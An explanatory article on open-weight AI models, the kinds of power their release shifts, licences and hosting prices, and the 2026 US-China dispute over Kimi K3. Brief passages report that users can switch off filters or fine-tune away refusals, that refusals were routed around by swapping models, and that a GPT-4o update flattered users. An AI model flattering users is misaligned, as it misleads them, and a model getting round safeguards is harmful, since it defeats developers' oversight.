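# Open-weight AI models, the distribution of power, and the race between the United States and China

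## What are open-weight models, and why are they argued over as a question of power?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The usual alternative is a closed model, whose parameters stay on servers controlled by the developer or a partner. Customers send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, come in both forms. In 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic sell their most capable models in closed form, while several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the parameters of some of their strongest. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how publishing parameters affects the balance of power between the makers of AI and everyone else, and about whether anyone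 can still prevent it.

### What a downloader gets

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by ("parameters" means much the same thing). A program sets them during training by repeatedly feeding the model text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. The layout of the layers and the code that runs them are short by comparison, and anyone who has these along with the weights can run the model without the developer.

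The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts the company's 2026 model, Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, about a hundred times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or sub-networks, for any given piece of text, but different text needs different experts, so the machine has to keep them all at hand. The newsletter Interconnected noted when the weights came out that running a model like this takes a lot of compute, meaning chips, servers and electricity. Someone without that hardware can choose a smaller open-weight model, since many run on an ordinary computer, or use a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them.

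Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately, keeping prompts, documents and answers on hardware they choose. Customers of a closed model have to send their data to someone else's hardware. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples so that it does a task better or behaves differently. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but through their own service and under their own rules. Researchers can inspect the numbers inside an open-weight model as it runs, while customers of a closed model ordinarily see only the output.

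People who have downloaded a model can also keep using it if it is later withdrawn. About a month before Kimi K3 appeared, the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Anthropic's customers had no copies they could keep using.

### What the developer gives up

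A company that serves a closed model can watch for suspicious use, change its filters overnight, cut off an account or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of a model's weights as the important boundary. Following earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, it lists five properties of models whose weights are public: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor or moderate use.

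The developer of a closed model can patch it or pull it from distribution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) illustrates this with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 after finding that the new version flattered its users. The publisher of an open-weight model can also release a better version, but cannot make anyone switch to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, that a developer cannot roll back released copies or guarantee that a fix will reach the people using them.

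Much the same is true of safeguards, the training and filters that developers use to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A developer can ship a filtering program alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* observes that a user running the model on their own machine can trivially switch it off. The user can also change the refusals trained into the weights by fine-tuning the model.

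Some monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are released. A host can see the traffic on its own servers and can turn customers away. But the developer cannot see the traffic on other people's servers, and no outsider can see what happens on a private machine. A developer can also release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this asymmetry among the defining features of the problem.

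### Open weights, open source and licences

Politicians and journalists often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of an equivalent definition for AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer has to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer also has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release typically includes the first of these items and little of the rest, as a comparison by the Open Source Initiative sets out:

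| Component | Open-weight release | Open-source AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes, where the law allows |
| Description of the data | Partial or none | Full |

The practical difference is that someone with only the weights can alter the model but cannot rebuild it, and cannot check what went into it. Volunteers tried the definition out on existing models while the Initiative was drafting it. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and the Grok model from Elon Musk's AI company failed, because of missing components or incompatible legal terms. (The Initiative adds that these results are not certifications.)

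Some critics find even this standard too loose. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objects that it permits secret training data, which he argues is in effect a neural network's source code. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. It adds that requiring all the data would shut out fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records, and confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

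Licences also differ, and those for the most capable models have been getting stricter. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost anything. According to Willison, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT text with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence keeps that condition and adds another. A company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions, so a bank could run K3 freely for its own staff. Interconnected considers the revenue threshold so low that almost every cloud platform will cross it, so Amazon would have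 to reach an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3.

That clause alone means K3 doesn't meet the open-source definition, and Willison credits Moonshot for using the term "open weight" in its own materials. A licence imposes only legal limits, so the file runs just as well for someone who ignores the terms.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to retrieve them. Meta itself published the weights of later Llama models.

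On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply as investors took in how close DeepSeek had come to the leading American companies.

Moonshot, a Beijing company, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot said the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in its tests. Technology shares fell again, in a sell-off that Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* likened to the DeepSeek episode. K3 was a closed model for its first eleven days, when people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and paid service. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet.

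By then the model was already a political issue in Washington. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was examining whether Chinese models were built on intellectual property taken from American companies. He raised the possibility of sanctions and of using the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to export to. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation of Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs so that it acquires some of Fable's abilities. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, and had used similar hardware in Thailand. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*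 (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. Moonshot denied the allegations, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

On 24 July, an industry letter urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic, which had not signed it, said three days later that it was not advocating a ban. By mid-October, the government had still not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). On 16 November, the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, the Associated Press reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

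### Four kinds of power

Almost everyone in this dispute talks about power, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The companies behind the July letter objected to leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is "too powerful to distribute" (Fortune, 2026). This is an opponent's description of Amodei's view. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that the struggle is over who supplies the building blocks of AI worldwide. Releasing a model's weights could affect one of these concerns without affecting the others, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of power.

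Market power is the ability to set the price of a service and decide who gets it. An AI developer with few rivals can raise its prices, drop a product, or refuse to serve a customer or a whole country. It has less of this power when its customers can switch to another supplier.

Control over one's own data and tools is a more local matter. A hospital that sends patient notes to an outside AI service depends on that service to handle them properly and to keep the model that the hospital's doctors have tested. The hospital has control in this sense when no one can share its data, or replace or alter its tools, without its consent.

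Power over how AI is built lies with the people who choose the training data, what a model will refuse, how large the next model will be, and whether to train it at all. Someone who is completely free to use a finished model can still have no say in the next one.

Political or military power is the ability of a government, company or faction to make others do what they otherwise would not. AI could contribute to that power through surveillance, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons, and less visibly by making one country dependent on technology that another supplies.

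The four can move in different directions at once. Suppose a government ministry outside China and the United States stops using an American service and runs Kimi K3 on its own servers. It gains control over its data and may well save money, but it has no say in how Moonshot trains the next Kimi. If GZERO Media is right that wide adoption of Chinese models could give Beijing more technological influence abroad, the ministry has also added a little to Beijing's political power. There is therefore no single answer to whether the release "spread power" in this case.

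### Two separate claims

The first disputed claim is that releasing weights spreads power from a few companies and governments toward the public. Testing this means comparing, for each kind of power, the effects of making a model's weights public with the effects of keeping them private. It also means weighing any gain against the harm people can do with a model that nobody can withdraw.

The other claim is that rivalry, above all between the United States and China, makes release unavoidable, because if one developer or government holds back, another will publish an equally good model. This claim is about whether anyone can prevent release, so it calls for different evidence, about who decides to publish weights, what they gain, and what might change their minds.

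Neither claim implies the other. Release could spread power and still be easy to stop, if it depends on the business plans of a handful of companies. It could also be unstoppable and do more harm than good, in which case it would make more sense to prepare for it than to argue over whether to permit it. In practice people confuse the two claims, and treat "it will happen anyway" as if it showed that release is a good thing.

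The claim about rivalry also has weaker and stronger versions. It is hard to doubt that someone will keep publishing some model's weights, given how many are already in circulation. A much bolder prediction is that open-weight models at or near the frontier will always appear within a few months of the closed ones. Kimi K3 shows that this was roughly true in July 2026, but not that the companies concerned will keep releasing such models.

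## How could releasing weights shift power toward the public?

People who say that releasing weights spreads power may mean that it makes AI cheaper, that it lets customers leave a supplier, or that it lets anyone use, adapt or study a model without permission. These mechanisms move different kinds of power to different people.

### Competition among hosts

In November 2025, only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, a closed model, while sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, use this pair to explain why open models are cheap to use. A host pays for chips, electricity and staff, but doesn't have to recover the cost of training, which someone else paid for. If it charges much more than its own costs, another host can offer the same weights for less. With enough hosts,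 the price should fall towards the cost of the compute.

Their evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one interface to many models and hosts and handles just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, open models there cost about 16% as much as closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Competition may not explain the whole price difference, because a smaller model also costs less to run.

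Hosts of the same model don't sell quite the same product, though. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tests to rival hosts of six open models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. A larger Llama model got between 40% and 75% of multi-step maths problems right, depending on the host, because hosts compress the weights to different degrees and use different software. More expensive hosts usually answered faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy. A buyer who tested the hosts and then chose the cheapest one within five percentage points of the best saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive host. Buyers who test hosts can therefore benefit from competition, while those who go by price alone can easily overpay or get a worse version of the model.

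Competition also doesn't always push the price down to cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an auction in which the cheapest host that meets a quality standard wins the work and is paid the second-lowest bid. In its experiments, the winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, which the paper interprets as a sign of inefficiency in today's fixed prices. These margins also suggest that hosts' costs differ a great deal. If one host has far lower costs than its rivals, competition can only push its price down to their costs, and it keeps the difference.

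Releasing weights can shift market power from developers to buyers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which is some evidence that sellers have lost market power. The index adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so two equal sellers would score 5,000 and five would score 2,000. New sellers of closed models also lower the index, so it doesn't measure how much open weights contributed to the fall. The paper also finds that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models did not fall steadily.

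### The option to leave

An open model can save a buyer money even if the buyer never uses it. Suppose a company values a closed model's output on some job at 12 dollars and an open model's at 9 dollars, and the open model costs 1 dollar to run. Using the open model would leave the company 8 dollars better off. The closed model's seller has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge at most 4 dollars (12 minus 8). Without the open model or another rival, it could charge up to 12 dollars.

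The cap equals the cost of running the open model plus the difference in value between the two outputs. It rises as the open model gets worse:

| Value of open output | Quality gap | Buyer's gain from the open model | Most the closed seller can charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $11 | $1 | $10 | $2 |
| $9 | $3 | $8 | $4 |
| $6 | $6 | $5 | $7 |
| $3 | $9 | $2 | $10 |
| $1 | $11 | $0 | $12 |

For each extra dollar of value buyers see in the closed model over the open one, the closed seller can charge a dollar more, until the open model is no longer worth running and stops limiting the closed seller's price. The option to switch to an open model therefore helps most when buyers have routine jobs, for which a weaker model is nearly as useful, and least when they need the best model available. That would be consistent with the persistently high prices of flagship models, although *Tiered Super-Moore's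 Law* attributes those prices to the premium on models that reason step by step.

Switching costs raise the cap too. If moving to the open model would cost the company 2 dollars a job in rewritten software and staff time, the closed seller can charge 6 dollars instead of 4. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that companies build an ecosystem around a closed model and that moving would be costly in the short run. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers two periods, in which a company first adapts an established developer's model and may later switch to a newcomer's. The experience the company gains with the first model favours staying, but if it can reuse that experience with the new model, the established developer finds it harder to keep the customer.

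A seller can also exploit customers without raising prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a model provider could slow a customer's requests, move them down the queue or declare the customer ineligible, and then plausibly blame capacity or safety. The provider has the most reason to do this when the customer's product competes with its own. A customer who can switch to an open model can leave without having to prove any mistreatment.

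The power at stake is again market power, and it goes to every buyer who could credibly leave, including those who stay.

Prices in the summer of 2026 offer a rough test. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model it had announced a month earlier, by 80%. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) points out that at the old price Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Anthropic then dropped a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, and on 21 August OpenAI cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for three months, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that customers were paying almost a quarter less for the leading American companies' models than in mid-July.

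The timing of these pricing decisions is consistent with pressure from the exit option, but the companies gave other reasons. OpenAI credited more efficient software, and Anthropic said it wanted to give customers stable costs. Willison notes that OpenAI had used Sol to reduce its own serving costs by 20%, which is about the size of the cut to Sol's input price but much smaller than the cut to Luna's. The American companies were also competing with each other, and nobody has separated the effect of that competition from the effect of open models.

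Meanwhile, some Chinese prices were rising. Huxiu reports that Moonshot raised its output price more than 3.5-fold with Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek had announced a large increase. Outlook Business' *China's AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI* lists K3 at 3 dollars per million input tokens (pieces of text roughly a word long) and 15 dollars per million output tokens, compared with 2 and 10 dollars for Claude Sonnet 5. Moonshot's licence may keep rivals from undercutting K3's price even though the weights are public, because larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement before they can sell the model commercially.

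It is unclear how many customers would leave over price. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter traffic, associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concludes that closed sellers keep their pricing power where the stakes are high. But that figure comes from comparing different models at different prices, not from tracking customers after their supplier raised its price, so it is a weak guide to how those customers would respond.

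### Use that no supplier can watch or cut off

People who run a model on their own hardware don't need a supplier's continuing consent, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disputed the reasoning but complied, and its only practical way to do so was to switch both models off for everyone. According to the statement, Anthropic had also been keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, a condition that a hospital might have found unacceptable even before the shutdown.

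Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, launched its GLM-5.2 model the next day and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that GLM-5.2 later proved useful in the investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. American closed tools had refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the investigators used GLM-5.2, which went through more than 17,000 actions. (An attacker with a downloaded model can get around a supplier's refusals in just the same way.)

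Using an open-weight model privately gives an organisation control over its data and tools. It also slightly reduces the political power of any government that could otherwise cut off foreign users by giving an order to one company. Both gains are largest for those who run the model themselves, which is expensive with the biggest models. Customers of a hosting company still depend on that company, but they can switch to another host and keep using the same model.

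### Adaptation to neglected languages and tasks

A closed developer has little commercial reason to improve its model in a language with few paying customers. If the weights are public, a university or ministry that has texts in that language can fine-tune the model on them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, lists low-resource languages, regional contexts and specialised professional work as areas where fine-tuning could help people whom proprietary developers might not prioritise. It also mentions places without a reliable internet connection, where a closed service may not work.

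Adapting an open model gives people only limited control over it. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, contrast open models with ordinary open-source software, in which a programmer can rewrite anything. Everyone who built on Meta's LLaMA had to accept Meta's choices about how to train it. Slater and Masiello offer BLOOM as a way around this. More than 1,000 researchers spent a year developing the model, which works in 46 human languages, with a grant worth about 3 million euros for time on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM's developers chose what went into it, which gave them some power over how AI is built. People who fine-tune another developer's model mainly gain control over their own tools, plus a say in the last stage of the model's training.

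### Outside study

Some research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers) requires direct access to the weights. Open weights also make results easier to check, because another group can run exactly the same file a year later, whereas a closed developer may have changed or retired its model by then. Concordia AI and Z.AI add in their framework that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with how the model behaves, and can rehearse attacks with the tools real attackers would use.

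Releasing weights gives researchers, journalists and regulators some indirect influence over how AI is built. They can embarrass a developer or give a regulator grounds to act, but they can't make the developer train the next model differently. Their findings about an open model also may not apply to a closed one built in another way.

### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement of the case is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers published on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

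The signatories argue that open weights widen access because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect more competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application builders, as well as among model developers. They say customers gain control because they can keep their data, test and adapt a model, run it where they like, and keep the expertise they build up.

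They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the June shutdown, for example, one order disabled two models for every customer at once. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that if a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one spreads to everything built on it.

The letter's signatories concede "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control and the difficulty of tracing or reversing modified versions. They still reject prohibition, arguing in part that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', a claim others dispute. They ask the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also want it to treat distillation as a legitimate technique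 and deal with unlawful copying separately.

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives more than 270 on 3 August. By then Amazon, the chip makers AMD and Intel, and hosts such as Groq and Together AI had also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups had already sent their own letter on 22 July,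 warning that a ban could create a monopoly among the AI giants.

### What the signatories stand to gain

Most of these companies would profit from the policy they recommend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explains that widely available models bring in more customers for the Nvidia chips that run them. Open models could matter even more to Nvidia if large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic switch to their own chips. Cloud companies can rent out servers to run models that someone else paid to train. Model-hosting companies depend on open weights even more directly, because their business is selling access to other developers' models. Replit, which sells programming tools built on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI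 competes with open models, but Forlini suggests that it may worry more about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

None of this makes the argument wrong. The cap in the worked example is 4 dollars no matter who calculates it, and the hosts' self-interest is part of the mechanism, because they undercut one another to win customers. But an argument from an interested party deserves a closer check for omissions. Apart from asking for more public support, the signatories don't explain who will pay to train the next frontier open model. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, open models rely largely on work that closed developers paid for. The low price of open models would then depend partly on spending by the companies whose revenue they reduce.

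Anthropic supports the economic part of the case for open weights, despite having strong commercial reasons to resist it. In the company's reply of 27 July, Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the text. The reply accepts that open weights expand access, give customers greater control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Amodei disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

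### Support from academic and public-interest writers

Academic and policy writers make much the same economic case, though some have ties to the industry. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter at launch, and Slater worked on public policy at Google until 2022. Readers can still check their reasoning and data.

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. The estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter to the whole market and leaves out switching costs, so the real saving would be smaller. Most customers stayed with closed models, perhaps because they valued reliability or a familiar brand, or didn't know about the alternatives. How much an open model limits the price a closed seller can charge depends on what buyers think the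 open model is worth, so a good benchmark score does little to hold that price down if buyers don't believe it.

The newsletter Interconnects, whose publisher also signed the letter, predicts that many companies will share the revenue from open models and together earn more than the frontier laboratories, but that those laboratories will still form an oligopoly much like the one in today's cloud market. Slater and Masiello had drawn a similar lesson from older software. Firefox, an open-source browser, gave people another choice and pushed its rivals to improve, yet a few companies still dominate the browser market. Android is also open source, but Google keeps considerable control over how it develops.

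## What kinds of power does releasing weights leave untouched?

Some critics expect open-weight models, like Firefox and Android, to widen choice without ending the dominance of a few companies. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) make the fullest case for this in *Open (For Business)*. They accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on a well-documented open model, and that a fairer AI industry would need such models, but they argue that open models are not enough to make the industry fairer.

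### The critics' argument

A large AI system depends on programming frameworks, compute, data, labour and the trained model itself. A company that publishes weights gives away the trained model. The main frameworks are also free, though Meta and Google steer them. Few companies can afford enough compute, data and labour, so someone who downloads a model can adjust it but can't build a comparable one. Its developer has already made the most important choices about what it learns. Anyone who wants to offer the model to many people also has to pay for servers, usually by renting them from a big cloud company.

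A company that controls the scarce ingredients can publish a model without endangering its position, and publishing may strengthen that position. Outside programmers improve the model for free, students learn the company's tools, and its lobbyists can tell regulators that the market is already open. Widder and his co-authors began writing because many of the companies lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation were the ones that open-source AI was supposed to threaten.

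A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. The paper notes that powerful actors also try to shape policy with the opposite claim, that open AI endangers safety.

The 2023 paper held that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy a large AI system from start to finish. More companies can evidently do so now. Moonshot, a start-up founded that same year, had come close to the best American models with its Kimi K3 by July 2026. How much of this ability reaches the public depends on the other ingredients, beginning with compute.

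### The hardware for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

To run a model at a useful speed, its operator normally loads all the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. The number of chips needed depends on how many bits the developer uses to store each parameter. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least ten H200s. At 8 bits, the weights take up twice as much memory and need at least twenty.

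| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Accelerators of 141 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 | 2.8 TB | 20 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 as published | mostly 4 | 1.56 TB | 12 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 | 4 GB | none, a laptop will do |

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, according to the model's description page. The download is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. Moonshot adapted K3 to 4 bits during training, so users are unlikely to shrink it much further without losing accuracy.

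Twelve accelerators is still a minimum, because K3 also needs working memory for the text it is handling. That text can run to a million tokens per request, and every simultaneous user adds to the total. Servers often hold eight accelerators each, so an operator would probably use two servers, with sixteen accelerators in total. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer would be needed. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

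Rental prices vary, but if an accelerator costs 3 dollars an hour, a round number chosen only to show the scale, sixteen would cost 48 dollars an hour, or about 420,000 dollars for a year of continuous use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a price of 10 dollars per million output tokens for K3's successor, which is the same size. The hourly rent would therefore buy 4.8 million output tokens from Moonshot. Leaving aside the charge for input, an organisation would save money with its own servers only if it produced more than that every hour, day and night. A large bank might produce that much, but a small clinic would pay more to use its own servers, in exchange for privacy.

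A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, but it is much weaker. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. In September, the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points. The best model that could run on a single server trailed by ten points, and the best that could run on a single accelerator trailed by twenty-three. Someone who wants near-frontier performance and complete privacy therefore needs a lot of hardware.

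Hosts can solve part of this problem. A host can rent the same sixteen accelerators, serve hundreds of customers with them and charge each customer only for the tokens they use. A start-up can then use K3 for a few dollars. The arithmetic is therefore a poor argument against the claim that open weights widen access. But it supports the critics' narrower point about who gets paid, because every host has to get chips from one of a few suppliers.

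In 2023 Widder and colleagues singled out Nvidia because most developers trained their models with CUDA, its proprietary software, which runs only on Nvidia chips. But AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Moonshot has also published some of the software it uses to run K3 efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), which should make it a little easier for others to host the model. Huawei's chips give Chinese developers a way around Nvidia and American export rules, but because Huawei is also a giant company, they do little to spread control of compute to the public.

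### Data, labour and distribution

The critics' claim about data has held up well. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the open-source definition requires. Fully open models remain the exception. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists SmolLM and Marin in addition to Pythia and OLMo, and notes that Nvidia releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models.

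Even public data takes work to use. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but a developer still has to remove spam and duplicates and decide how much of each kind of text to include. BLOOM's makers combined 498 datasets and did some of the filtering by hand.

Developers also pay people to rate a model's answers and to label harmful material so that the model learns to avoid it. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for this through an outsourcing company, and Widder and colleagues describe them repeatedly reading horrific text for low wages. Releasing a model's weights shares the results of this work but gives the workers no more say over their conditions or the model.

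Skilled staff are also scarce among the organisations that use open models. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure or compute, named by 27%. But 24% named maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Cheaper chips would therefore remove only part of the difficulty. An organisation without engineers may stay with a closed service that handles deployment, maintenance and support, even if an open model would cost less.

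Control of distribution has become more concentrated since 2023. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported 7.5 billion dollars. The next month Nvidia paid nearly 13 billion dollars for Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, now owns the main site for finding models that run on them, and could use it to favour software that works best on its own hardware. It has less control over the models themselves. Moonshot, for example, also offers K3 through ModelScope, a Chinese site, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. A rival can also set up a download site far more easily than a chip factory.

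### Dependence on the next release

People can keep using a model they have downloaded, but it falls behind newer ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open model. Users can fine-tune K3.1 Pro for their own tasks, but they lack the data, staff and compute to train a new generation.

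If IBM had stopped paying for work on the open-source operating system Linux, other programmers could have carried on from the same code. Moonshot's users would find this harder because they have the finished weights but not the data or the full training process, and retraining would cost far more than most volunteers could raise.

The decision to publish therefore stays with the developer. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, did not release those of its Muse Spark model, and that Alibaba increasingly offers its Qwen models first, or only, on its own service. Moonshot made customers wait twelve days for the weights of K3.1 Pro, about as long as for K3. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licence more permissive, and Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer. The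 Chinese government may also have a say, since according to Inc. Russia it has required registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open weights, from 16 October.

Developers also decide what goes into an open model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. It reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems in one demanding security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The choice may well have been sensible, but Moonshot made it alone, and the people who rely on the model for defence had to accept the result.

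### Licences that bring large hosts back to the developer

K3.1 Pro's licence, like K3's, requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers selling K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. If hosts were competing freely, some would probably charge less. But one day's prices aren't enough to show that the licence was responsible, because high demand and a shortage of hardware for such a large model could also have kept prices up.

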